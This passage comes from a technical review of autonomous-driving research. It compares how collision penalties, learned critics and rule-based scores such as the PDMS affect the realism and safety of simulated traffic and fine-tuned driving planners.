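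They used the same kind of control for added safety penalties, which subtracted up to one point for a collision and one for leaving the road. The penalty lowered the PDMS from 88.84 to 88.68 when applied to the position network and to 88.66 when applied to the heading network, but neither drop was clearly distinguishable from chance. With the heading penalty, the number of test scenes with a collision deduction fell from 204 to 201, but the number in which the car left the road rose from 497 to 522. The PDMS already multiplies a plan's score by its collision and road sub-scores, so the penalties mostly repeated rules already in the reward.

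## Loss of realism in simulated traffic

Simulated traffic should drive the way people do, so a rule term that makes it safer can make it less useful by distorting speeds, paths or lane changes. RAIL's penalties brought even some unpenalised behaviour closer to the human data. In a later comparison at the German car-parts maker Bosch, penalties mostly had the opposite effect.

### Bosch's comparison

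Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, trained the same policy network with and without a collision loss. They used exiD, a dataset of 16 hours of drone footage of traffic from seven locations around German motorway entries and exits. They cut the recordings into 5,750 ten-second scenes, with two time steps per second, and kept 552 for testing. In the tests below, the network drove every vehicle at once, about 26 per scene.

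Bitzer and colleagues added the loss to two training methods. In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives for the full ten seconds, and training reduces the squared distance between its path and the recorded one. The other method adds MGAIL, the form of adversarial imitation that Waymo compared with BC-SAC. They trained each version five times, starting from cloned policies with different random seeds.

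The collision rate is the percentage of vehicles that touch another vehicle at least once in a scene. The off-road rate is the percentage of time steps that vehicles spend outside the motorway lanes. Displacement error covers the first five seconds.

### Comparing distributions

Displacement error penalises a simulated driver who changes lanes two seconds later than the recorded one, though both may be driving quite normally. Bitzer and colleagues therefore also compare distributions. They sort the speeds of all the simulated cars into a histogram with 100 equal bins, do the same for the recorded cars, and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

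JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

P and Q are the human and simulated shares in each bin, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P log(P / M) over the bins. The divergence is 0 when the histograms match and log 2, or 0.69, when they do not overlap. They repeat the calculation for acceleration and for the number of lane changes.

Suppose 30% of human drivers change lanes once and the rest never do, while in the simulation 20% change lanes once and the rest never do. The average distribution M is then 25% and 75%, the two KL terms are 0.0064 and 0.0070, and the divergence is their mean, 0.0067. Bitzer and colleagues report the divergence in hundredths, so with natural logarithms this would appear as 0.67.

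The measure does not depend on when or where each speed occurs, or on how far apart the bins are. If every recorded speed fell in one bin and every simulated speed in the next, the divergence would be as large as if they were 50 bins apart. Because the bins span the whole range of values, one car with an extreme acceleration can widen them all and hide smaller differences.

### Fewer collisions, more time off the road

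These results are from training in which the policy also controlled every vehicle. Each ± gives the standard deviation over the five runs, and the last three columns are divergences in hundredths. In the adversarial rows, the policy draws each movement from a single normal (Gaussian) distribution.

| Training | Collisions (%) | Off road (%) | Displacement error (m) | Speed | Acceleration | Lane changes |
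|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop imitation | 0.51 ± 0.11 | 0.68 ± 0.31 | 1.25 ± 0.13 | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 1.05 ± 0.38 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| With collision loss | 0.39 ± 0.42 | 2.52 ± 1.15 | 3.57 ± 3.31 | 3.24 ± 5.78 | 2.50 ± 1.70 | 0.66 ± 0.40 |
| Imitation and adversarial | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.59 ± 0.35 | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.15 |
| With collision loss | 0.17 ± 0.09 | 2.28 ± 0.84 | 1.47 ± 0.09 | 0.23 ± 0.05 | 2.35 ± 0.48 | 0.26 ± 0.21 |

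In closed-loop imitation, the evidence that reward augmentation reduces collisions is weaker than the evidence that it increases off-road driving. The collision rate fell by 0.12 points, but with five runs per version, the standard error of that difference is about 0.19. Off-road driving rose by more than three standard errors. The mean displacement error nearly tripled, though one failed run may account for much of the increase. Four runs at about 2.1 m and one at 9.5 m would give the published mean and spread.

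The adversarial version gives clearer evidence because its results vary much less between runs. The number of vehicles that collided fell from about 56 in the whole test set to 24. Time off the road almost quadrupled, displacement error rose by more than half, and the divergences for speed and acceleration nearly tripled. A version that draws movements from a mixture of normal distributions gave similar results, with collisions falling from 0.35% to 0.17% and off-road driving rising from 0.36% to 1.49%.

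Bitzer and colleagues write that the loss left all three divergences worse or equal, but in the Gaussian version the lane-change divergence improved from 0.32 to 0.26. The change is well within the variation between runs. Lane-change counts are also a weak test by themselves, because a rule-based driver scored 0.23, better than every row in the table, despite an acceleration divergence of 17.64.

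They chose the training settings by searching on separate validation scenes and published one result per method. A weaker collision loss might have kept much of the safety gain with less loss of realism, but these results cannot show whether it would.

### Training one car among replayed ones

Bitzer and colleagues also trained policies to control a single car while the others followed their recorded paths, then let those policies drive all the cars in the test. Each cell gives the result without the collision loss, then with it.

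| Training | Collisions (%) | Off road (%) | Displacement error (m) | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop imitation | 0.63 → 0.39 | 1.46 → 0.75 | 1.69 → 1.83 | 0.63 → 0.88 |
| With adversarial, Gaussian | 0.65 → 1.28 | 1.59 → 2.23 | 1.16 → 1.59 | 0.14 → 0.80 |
| With adversarial, mixture | 0.44 → 0.54 | 1.12 → 1.34 | 1.14 → 1.46 | 0.20 → 0.40 |

Here the loss halved off-road driving in closed-loop imitation and doubled collisions in the Gaussian adversarial version. Differences between runs can't explain changes this large. Collisions may have risen because the traffic changed between training and testing, as in Koeberle and colleagues' roundabout.

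Displacement error and speed divergence rose in all six comparisons, off-road driving rose in five, and collisions fell in four. The most consistent drawback of the collision loss in this study was therefore less humanlike paths and speeds, although the increase in off-road driving was more striking.

### How avoiding cars can push a car off the road

The study does not show why off-road driving increased. A plausible explanation is that the loss penalised only collisions, so vehicles could avoid them by leaving the road without incurring another penalty.

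Suppose two cars are about to overlap by 0.4 m sideways and 4 m lengthwise. One can avoid the other by moving 0.4 m aside or dropping back 4 m. The imitation loss squares these distances, which gives 0.16 for moving aside and 16 for dropping back. Bitzer and colleagues weighted the two directions differently because cars on motorways move little sideways, but even if sideways errors counted ten times as much, the loss for moving aside would be a tenth of the loss for dropping back. If the car has only 0.3 m between its side and the edge of the road, moving aside avoids the collision with almost no imitation loss but puts the car 0.1 m off the road.

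The vehicle model may have made this easier. The policy outputs the car's next position directly instead of steering and acceleration, so a simulated car can slide sideways in a way that a real one can't.

The RTR results fit this explanation, because RTR penalised both collisions and road departures, and both fell. But sideways dodging can't explain everything, because it doesn't explain why off-road driving halved in one of the single-car tests.

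### A speed score that favoured standing still

A traffic model can also meet a hand-written target by hardly driving at all. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026; a different group from the Lu and colleagues behind BC-SAC) presents a model whose user can ask for a certain kind of driver, such as a more careful one. A program scores every recorded drive for safety, road keeping, speed and acceleration, and the model learns to generate drives that match given scores. The user then requests a higher score on one of the four. The scores steer the finished model and are not a training reward, but a badly written score can cause similar problems.

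Each score is a sum of penalties. The speed score penalises moving and turning fast, so a higher score means slower driving, and a car that never moves gets the best score. After 40,000 training steps, the model responded six times as strongly to a request for a higher speed score as the final version did after 200,000, so by this measure alone the early version was much easier to control.

Lu and colleagues found the problem by checking whether the driving was physically plausible. They counted a vehicle as stalled if it moved less than 0.1 m in a step, or less than 1 m/s at ten steps per second.

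| Measure, with speed steering | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in speed score | 51.3 | 8.15 |
| Vehicles stalled | 75.9% | 65.1% |
| Average speed, compared with the recordings | 61% | 94.7% |
| Off the road after 8 s | 34.6% | 32.5% |

Comparing speeds is the most informative check. The stall rate has to be compared with a baseline, because most vehicles stall in the final version too. Steering raised that version's stall rate by only 2.1 percentage points, so the other stalled vehicles were probably parked or waiting in traffic. The off-road rate would not have shown the problem.

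The paper presents stalling as one of two failures that its "soft eligibility gates" address. These gates apply the safety and road scores to every vehicle, with less weight far from a hazard, instead of only to vehicles within a fixed distance or time of one. But a version with the old fixed limits and 200,000 training steps also kept 94% of the recorded speed. The improvement more likely came from longer training, or from the extra map information and varied starting points that this version also had. Stalling partly returned when the user's request was five times as strong. Steering then stalled 4.6 points more vehicles, and average speed fell to 89.1% of the recorded level.

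The same checks support the safety control. Asking for a safer driver added only 0.9 points of stalling, and the cars kept 97.9% of the recorded speed, so they did not become safer just by stopping. The road-keeping control is more doubtful. Its score rose by 0.61 when Lu and colleagues measured each drive against the average for similar scenes, but fell by 0.12 when they used the plain penalty for being off the road or near its edge.

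### DecompGAIL's learned critic

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DecompGAIL* that hand-written terms build in the designer's assumptions and may not capture how people really drive. Their method improves the critic instead. In PS-GAIL, the method to which RAIL added its penalties, the critic scores each car based on everything around it. If two neighbours crash into each other, a car that is driving well also gets a low score, because human recordings rarely contain such a scene. Guo and colleagues found that the scores became more erratic, and the traffic less realistic, as the critic took in more neighbours.

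DecompGAIL splits the critic in two. One part gives a score S for how human a car's movement looks on the map. The other gives a score I for the car and each neighbour as a pair, and it never sees how the neighbours treat each other. The reward for one step is

r = −log(1 − S) − Σ w log(1 − I), where w = α exp(−d / β)

The sum is over the neighbours, and d is the distance to each. The best settings were α = 10 and β = 2.5. If d is in metres, a neighbour has a weight of 1.35 at 5 m and 0.18 at 10 m. Each car also receives a share of its neighbours' rewards, so that it doesn't gain by making their driving worse.

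The designer's choices still matter in this formula because every neighbour adds a positive amount, and closer neighbours add more, so a car could increase its reward by crowding others. The critic must penalise such driving enough to cancel the gain.

In two example scenes, the critic gave low scores to a car that nearly hit another and to one drifting towards the edge of the road, although nobody had written a rule against either. Guo and colleagues tested the method on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The challenge's realism score uses 32 simulations of each scene and measures how probable the recorded driving is among them. It covers speeds and accelerations, distances and collisions between road users, and position on the road, but not displacement error.

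DecompGAIL starts from SMART-tiny, a model trained by imitation. SMART-R1 and RLFTSim fine-tune models from the same family with reinforcement learning, and RLFTSim uses the realism score as the reward. The displacement error is measured on the closest of the 32 simulations.

| Model | Realism | Speeds and accelerations | Interactions | Map | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 0.4919 | 0.8152 | 0.9176 | 1.42 m |
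| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.4944 | 0.8110 | 0.9201 | 1.29 m |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 0.4927 | 0.8129 | 0.9183 | 1.33 m |
| SMART-tiny | 0.7814 | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 | 1.39 m |

DecompGAIL had the highest realism score of the models in Guo and colleagues' comparison, by 0.0006. In Lu and colleagues' results for the same challenge, the recorded human drives score 0.833, so DecompGAIL closed about a tenth of the gap between SMART-tiny and human driving. Its displacement error was slightly worse than SMART-tiny's, which Guo and colleagues attribute to matching the distribution of human driving instead of individual paths.

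They also removed each part of the critic in turn, testing on 880 validation scenes.

| Critic used in fine-tuning | Realism | Interactions | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7836 | 0.8204 | 0.8926 |
| Pairs of cars only | 0.7801 | 0.8248 | 0.8795 |
| Map only | 0.7772 | 0.8132 | 0.8869 |
| Both | 0.7889 | 0.8283 | 0.8948 |

A critic that scored only pairs of cars improved interactions but made driving on the map worse. The Bosch work showed the same pattern with a hand-written rule. Fine-tuning with either half of the critic alone made the traffic less realistic than no fine-tuning.

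The experiments compare DecompGAIL with plain PS-GAIL and other models, but not with a version of DecompGAIL that also penalizes collisions and leaving the road. They show that a better critic can reduce the need for such penalties, but not whether adding them would still help. A penalty could even raise the realism score directly, because the score includes collisions and road departures, which are rare in human driving.

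### Driving learned from rewards alone

Without an imitation signal to keep it near human driving, a policy trained by self-play on rewards alone differs from people mainly in speed. The displacement error of Cornelisse and colleagues' reward-only policy was 13.33 m along the direction of travel and 2.39 m to the side. With 30 minutes of human data, these fell to 5.56 m and 1.27 m. Their videos show that most of the sideways error came from swerving around replayed cars. The reward-only cars also followed more closely, cut in more and yielded less at intersections.

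Chang and colleagues found the same weakness. Their reward-only policy scored 0.327 on the part of the realism score that covers speeds and accelerations, compared with 0.411 when a KL penalty kept it close to a model of human driving and 0.490 for the best imitation model. The scores for interactions were much closer together, at 0.751, 0.779 and 0.792 respectively. They attribute the weakness partly to the goal-reaching reward, which again encourages cars to hurry.

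*TerraTransfer* (2026) reports higher realism for a self-play policy, 0.89 and 0.86 in two settings, but speed and acceleration were again the least humanlike, at 0.48 and 0.51. Its total scores are not comparable with those from the Waymo challenge because it used traffic from a different dataset, nuScenes.

Low realism scores can also be unfair. Chang and colleagues show a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and the simulated car drove straight on. The simulated car stayed on the road but received a low map score because it didn't turn. When sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to collide or leave the road, a simulated car scores better by repeating the error.

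Direct tests of road manners avoid this difficulty. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with rewards for progress and lane position and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, red lights and harsh acceleration. On Waymo recordings, the policy's displacement error was 8.34 m. In 127 of 128 tests that began in the wrong lane for a turn, it moved to the correct lane in time, though before left turns it changed lanes only one to three seconds ahead of the turn.

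The policy did not learn who has priority. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a line telling it to give way. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road let the other go first. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome only once. The reward covered collisions but not priority, so the cars found their own way of avoiding each other. Testing a vehicle in such traffic would show little about whether it can rely on others to give way. A policy's own score also depends on the traffic around it. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found that a self-play policy scored 59 out of 100 among self-play traffic but 37 among replayed human drivers.

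The red-light penalty in Tartu applied when a car crossed the stop line on red, but the line covered only the car's own lane, so a car could avoid the penalty by driving around the line. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations on a separate benchmark. Most arose because the benchmark defined a violation differently, but in about 16% the car drove around the end of the line through the oncoming lane.

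## Higher scores without better driving

A higher PDMS is weak evidence of better driving when the planner was trained on the PDMS, because the same formula supplies both the reward and the test score. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu and colleagues looked for independent evidence by comparing seven released planners before and after optimisation on a rule-based score. They ran both versions of each planner on the same 12,146 NAVSIM test scenes and measured features of the plans that the PDMS ignores.

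The comparisons involve different kinds of change. ReCogDrive (2B and 8B versions), Qwen-Drive and NoRD were trained by imitation and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The two DiffusionDrive planners are successive releases. GTRS-Dense switched from learning expert paths to learning rule scores. TOAD leaves the network unchanged and searches for a plan with a higher predicted PDMS each time it plans.

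| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
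| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.875 → 0.866 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.849 → 0.840 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

Direction and lane keeping scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Heading jitter measures how much a planned path wobbles, so lower is better. Each scene either passes or fails on lane keeping, so the drop for ReCogDrive-2B means that in about 700 more scenes than before, the car stayed over half a metre from the lane centre for roughly two seconds outside junctions.

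To score a plan, the program has a controller drive a simulated car along it, measures the car's motion, converts the measurements into sub-scores and combines them. A change in driving can be lost at any of these steps.

### Rules missing from the score

The PDMS gives no weight to the direction of travel. Zhu and colleagues tested the consequences with pairs of plans that had identical speeds. In each pair, one plan followed the centre of the route and the other ran 1.75 or 3.5 m to one side. They kept 42 pairs in which both plans avoided at-fault collisions and stayed on the road, with nearly equal progress and identical scores for time to collision and comfort. The shifted plans travelled an average of 8.80 m against the traffic direction shown on the map. The mean PDMS of the two groups differed by 0.00002. If direction had been a gate, as it is in the EPDMS, the difference would have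 been about 0.80.

This experiment shows that the score permits wrong-way driving, but not that training leads to it. In the fine-tuned planners, direction compliance fell by only 0.013 for ReCogDrive-2B and 0.006 for ReCogDrive-8B, and Qwen-Drive's change was too small to distinguish from chance. Training on the score would push a planner into the wrong lane only if doing so improved something else in the score.

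On a set of harder scenes, one round of TOAD's search raised the PDMS by 0.008 but lowered direction compliance from 0.94 to 0.91. A second version of TOAD used a score that included direction in its search, and compliance rose slightly, from 0.9933 to 0.9944 on the recorded scenes. The two versions also differ in their networks and other weights, so the comparison only suggests that leaving direction out of the score caused the drop.

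Extended comfort, which the PDMS also omits, deteriorated much more. A model fails this EPDMS sub-score if, for example, the accelerations in two consecutive plans typically differ by more than 0.7 m/s² where the plans overlap. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs ten families of driving models under common test conditions, measured extended comfort before and after fine-tuning, on a scale of 0 to 100.

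| Planner | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.2 → 27.5 | 86.4 → 81.3 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 85.4 → 21.5 | 86.7 → 80.7 |
| Qwen-Drive | 63.7 → 19.7 | 85.8 → 82.0 |
| NoRD | 81.9 → 80.0 | 76.3 → 84.5 |

Extended comfort carries 2 of the 16 weight points in the EPDMS, so a 59-point fall in the extended comfort score can lower the total by up to 7.3 points. This drop turned ReCogDrive-2B's improvement into a loss.

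Zhu and colleagues found that the same planner's EPDMS rose from 0.834 to 0.854. The results differ mainly because they rescored single plans, which leaves out extended comfort. When they ran the official two-stage test, which includes extended comfort, neither ReCogDrive planner nor Qwen-Drive showed a clear change in the total, while NoRD's total rose from 0.178 to 0.257. Whether fine-tuning appears to help, hurt or do nothing on what is nominally the same extended score therefore depends on extended comfort, a sub-score that the training reward never contained.

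### What pass-or-fail thresholds conceal

The comfort sub-score is part of the PDMS, but it hardly ever changes. Across all the planners and scenes that Zhu and colleagues tested on NAVSIM, planners failed the comfort check in 410 of 291,504 cases, or 0.14%. For the two DiffusionDrive planners and the human drivers, the measurement closest to its limit averaged about a third of that limit. A planner can therefore drive much less smoothly without losing a point.

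DiffusionDrive's second version chooses from 800 candidate plans. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several plans tied for the highest PDMS, with an average of 147 plans per tie. Peak sideways acceleration among the tied plans ranged from about 1 to 6 m/s², so choosing by PDMS does not favor the gentler ones.

Plan-R1, a planner for nuPlan, shows what can happen to a thresholded quantity during training. In the nuPlan benchmark, the car drives for 15 seconds in closed loop and replans ten times per second. Plan-R1's fine-tuning reward included gates for collisions and leaving the road, and the same kind of pass-or-fail comfort term.

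| Measure | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop score | 0.855 → 0.889 | 0.810 → 0.877 |
| Stayed on the road | 0.942 → 0.984 | 0.948 → 0.981 |
| Comfort sub-score | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.996 → 0.987 |
| Peak forward jerk (m/s³) | 0.77 → 0.90 | 0.85 → 1.05 |
| Planned heading jitter (rad) | 1.78 → 1.55 | 1.44 → 0.90 |

Peak jerk rose by 18% in replayed traffic and by 24% in reactive traffic, while the comfort sub-score barely moved. This is good evidence that the threshold hides changes, but it does little to show that Plan-R1 drives worse. Even the higher average is about a quarter of NAVSIM's limit for forward jerk, which is 4.13 m/s³. The planner also left the road less often, obeyed speed limits more often and planned steadier paths, and most people would probably accept slightly more jerk in exchange.

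Thresholds can also exaggerate small differences between plans. Fu and colleagues sampled six plans per scene from one of their own planners. In 143 scenes, the best and worst plans stayed within a metre of each other, but their scores differed by at least 50 points out of 100. In one of these scenes, no plan was more than about half a metre from another, yet two scored about 87 and the other four scored zero for leaving the road.

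In three comparisons of ReCogDrive-2B before and after reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the PDMS rose by 4.14 to 4.84 points. Between 52% and 57% of the gain came from plans that had failed a gate and now passed it. Some of these plans may now avoid a serious error, but others may have moved only a few centimetres to the correct side of a line.

Reporting the best of several plans is misleading because of the same cliffs. For the planners in the study that generate varied plans, scoring six plans and keeping the best added 0.90 to 1.34 points, more than the 0.83-point gap between the first- and fifth-ranked earlier methods.

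### Erratic plans and the tracking controller

Zhu and colleagues rescored DiffusionDrive's plans, replacing the comfort threshold with a continuous score that fell steadily as the car approached any limit. The second version still beat the first, keeping 65% of its lead on one set of scenes and 75% on another, even though its plans wobble three times as much. The new score still measured the motion of the simulated car, which is much smoother than the plan.

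In NAVSIM, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard tracking controller, computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow the planned path, and a simple vehicle model moves the car. The controller balances accuracy against control effort, so the car does not follow the path exactly and cuts through sharp zigzags.

Heading jitter measures the plan before this happens. A plan has eight points, half a second apart, and θ is the direction of each segment between them. Jitter is

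Σ |θᵢ₊₁ − 2θᵢ + θᵢ₋₁|

On a steady curve the direction changes by the same amount at each step, so every term is zero. If the direction alternates between 0° and 8°, each of the six terms is 16° and the sum is 96°, or 1.68 rad, which is almost exactly the average for ReCogDrive-2B after fine-tuning. The direction can jump when a car is barely moving, so some of this jitter may come from very short plans.

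The planned speeds also became more uneven. ReCogDrive-2B's average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² in the plans but only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² in the simulated car. Qwen-Drive's planned peak rose from 0.67 to 1.65 m/s², while its simulated peak fell from 0.32 to 0.28 m/s².

To test whether the erratic motion affected the score, Zhu and colleagues edited finished plans. In plans from the second version of DiffusionDrive, they averaged each point with its neighbours. This moved points by about 0.4 m and removed 70–74% of the jitter, but changed the PDMS by less than 0.01. They also evened out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans, which nearly halved the largest speed change and lowered the PDMS by only 0.0002. The reward therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged the erratic motion.

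A real car also has a tracking controller, so a wobbly plan could still produce a smooth ride. But a planner that relies on one controller to smooth its plans may drive badly with another.

### The reversal test

Zhu and colleagues tested this directly by changing how the car carries out its plans. They used 288 four-second scenes from the WorldEngine simulator. Its designers had chosen these scenes because another planner failed in them. The planner being tested received new camera images and planned again every half second, while other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

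In one condition, the LQR controller and vehicle model drove the car. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned for the next half second, including its speed. Both conditions had the same scenes, scoring, traffic and first plan from each planner. The table shows the PDMS before and after optimisation.

| Planner | Tracking controller | Change | Playback | Change |
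|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

Fine-tuning helped both ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive under the controller and hurt them under playback. Under the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 scenes before fine-tuning and 27 after. Under playback, it left the road in 26 scenes before and 111 after, or 39% of the scenes. These differences are far too large to come from the choice of scenes.

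The results show that the benefit of fine-tuning depends on the planner and controller together. A company that installed one of these planners with a different controller could not assume that any of the benefit would remain. The results do not show that the fine-tuned planners would crash on a real road, because playback is not a more realistic test. It lets a car adopt any planned speed at once, which no real car can do.

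Heading jitter is unlikely to explain the reversals in general. Qwen-Drive had the largest reversal, but its jitter barely rose. Its jitter may have stayed low because fine-tuning was limited to smooth changes. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* adopts this limit because independent noise at each point would mostly produce wobble. The model's plans changed mainly in how fast the car should go.

### How replanning can build up speed

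When Zhu and colleagues froze Qwen-Drive's first plan and carried it out for the full four seconds, switching from the controller to playback lowered the fine-tuned planner's score by only 0.005. The large loss appeared when the planner kept replanning.

Under playback, the planned speed becomes the car's actual speed at the next step. Each change in speed then has two parts:

change in speed = change the last plan intended + revision by the new plan

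Suppose a plan gives 7 m/s for the next step and 6.5 m/s for the one after. The simulator sets the car to 7 m/s, and the planner then produces a new plan that gives 9 m/s for the next step. The old plan had the car slowing by 0.5 m/s, but the new plan's speed for that step is 2.5 m/s higher, so the car speeds up by 2 m/s. The car can therefore accelerate throughout even if every plan has it slowing down.

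Qwen-Drive behaved similarly. After fine-tuning, its average revision was +2.17 m/s under playback and +0.58 m/s with the controller. Before fine-tuning, both averages were slightly negative. In an earlier playback run of the same test, 83% of the fine-tuned planner's plans had the car slowing down just after the next step. In one scene, the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction. The experiment does not show how much these revisions lowered the score.

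Qwen-Drive's reward included a term for staying near the recorded human path, but it did not prevent the reversal. The term scores one plan at a time, so a planner can stay close to the human path in every training example and still drift away from it over a series of plans.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they adapted a different planner to a new vehicle and city. They fine-tuned it on an extended version of the PDMS that also covers stop signs and crossings. Its score for single plans rose from 0.784 to 0.809, but in 90 closed-loop events its success rate fell from 84.4% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 7.8% to 12.2%.

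They traced this to the start of each plan. With the camera image held fixed, the imitation-trained planner planned a speed 0.64 m/s above the car's current speed, and fine-tuning did not reduce this offset, which was then 0.70 m/s. Such an offset barely affected the score, which changed by less than 0.001 on average when they made the start of recorded human paths 1 m/s faster. But the car carries out only the start of each plan before replanning, so it repeats the error with each new plan.

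The offset is a better explanation for why fine-tuning failed to improve safety than for why collisions increased. Imitation had already produced nearly all of the offset, and the 0.06 m/s that fine-tuning added seems too small to account for the additional crashes. Success also fell by only about six events, which could partly be due to chance.

The proposed remedy scores what happens when the planner acts repeatedly. During training, the planner receives recorded camera images but its own simulated speed and position, carries out the start of a plan, and plans again. The reward is

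R = S × (0.5 + 0.5 H)

where S is the rule score of the resulting drive. H is 1 if the first change in speed is within 1 m/s of the range seen in human driving, and falls to 0 over the next 1 m/s. H is also 0 if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. A safe drive that scores 0.9 but begins with an abnormal burst of speed therefore earns 0.45.

This raised the success rate to 95.2% and reduced the speed offset to −0.07 m/s. Most of the gain came from scoring the repeated drive, since S alone reached 94.4%. The human range made little difference to success but kept the single-plan score from falling. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on NAVSIM scenes, however, ordinary fine-tuning raised the success rate from 88.3% to 89.6% rather than causing a reversal. The new reward raised it to 90.9%. Training on single plans is risky, but it does not always make closed-loop driving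 worse.

### Why NoRD kept its gain

NoRD is the clearest case in which a higher score meant better driving. Its PDMS rose more than any other planner's, and its direction, lane keeping and heading jitter all improved. The distance between its plans and the simulated car's path hardly changed. It also kept its gain under both the controller and playback. In the WorldEngine scenes, the fine-tuned NoRD scored 0.648 with the controller and 0.672 under playback, while the fine-tuned Qwen-Drive scored 0.834 and 0.398.

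One possible reason is that NoRD uses a fixed vocabulary of human driving, which limits zigzags and abnormal bursts of speed. Plan-R1 gives this idea some support. It also uses a fixed vocabulary, with 1,024 pieces, and the jitter in its plans fell during fine-tuning even though the planner already scored well.

Another possibility is that NoRD started from a low level and had more real mistakes to correct. Rawal and colleagues limited its imitation training so that it would learn mostly through reinforcement learning, and they found that the first version failed at difficult manoeuvres such as sharp turns more often than it succeeded. Such a planner can gain many points by learning to turn without hitting anything. After fine-tuning, NoRD's PDMS of 0.846 was still below ReCogDrive-2B's score before fine-tuning, and its plans still wobbled more than ReCogDrive-2B's had. The theory of proxy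 rewards suggests that further training might have brought the same side effects.

TOAD complicates both explanations. It had the highest starting score and no vocabulary of human movements, yet its gain also remained after the change to playback. Its search penalises discomfort and straying from the original plan, and it does not change the network.

Zhu and colleagues' study cannot separate these causes because the planners also differ in their networks, inputs and training methods. NoRD, for instance, used Dr. GRPO without a KL penalty. To isolate the vocabulary's effect, researchers would have to train two versions of one planner from the same starting score, one with the vocabulary and one that can draw any path. To isolate the effect of the starting point, they would have to fine-tune the same planner twice, once after short imitation training and once after long.

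### Sensitivity to degraded images

NAVSIM's test images are mostly clear, so its scores are a poor measure of driving with blurred or badly lit images. Fu and colleagues trained a version of ReCogDrive-2B by imitation on a mixture of normal, blurred and darkened images. The resulting model lost an average of only 0.38 PDMS points on blurred and darkened test images. They then fine-tuned it with GRPO on clear images.

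| Test images | After imitation | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 86.82 | 91.05 |
| Blurred | 86.29 | 89.65 |
| Darkened | 86.58 | 90.78 |
| Motion blur | 86.10 | 89.80 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 85.84 | 89.91 |
| Noise | 86.09 | 90.23 |

After fine-tuning, the average score loss on blurred and darkened images grew by 0.46 points, to 0.84. On blurred images, the planner did somewhat worse on time to collision and at-fault collisions and somewhat better on progress. It still scored higher than before on every kind of image in the table. Fine-tuning made the planner more sensitive to poor images but not worse at driving with them, at least by the PDMS.

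The effect also varied between planners. Fine-tuning mostly left the loss unchanged for ReCogDrive planners without the special imitation training. Qwen-Drive's loss on blurred and darkened images shrank by 1.04 points, and NoRD's grew by 0.60.

NoRD's result may have a harmless cause. When Fu and colleagues replaced every camera image with plain grey, the imitation-trained version of NoRD lost only 18.6 points, while two other planners each lost more than 43. NoRD apparently made little use of its cameras, so blur could not lower its score much. A small loss on degraded images is a good sign only if the planner loses a lot when the images are removed. After fine-tuning, NoRD's loss on grey images was 17.7 points larger, so it had begun to rely more on its cameras.

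### Checks on a higher score

These studies support measuring something outside the reward before and after fine-tuning. For planners trained on the PDMS, extended comfort was the most revealing measure because it showed disagreement between consecutive plans without requiring a new simulator. Fu and colleagues suggest adding it to the reward. That might improve comfort, but developers would then need another measure, one the planner had not trained on, as an independent check.

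Continuous values should appear beside the thresholded ones. Peak jerk in m/s³ shows a change that a comfort pass rate of 99% conceals, and comparing it with the limit shows whether the change matters. Gated scores also need to be taken apart. The PDMS sets progress to zero when a plan fails a gate, so

reported progress = share of plans that pass × average progress of those plans

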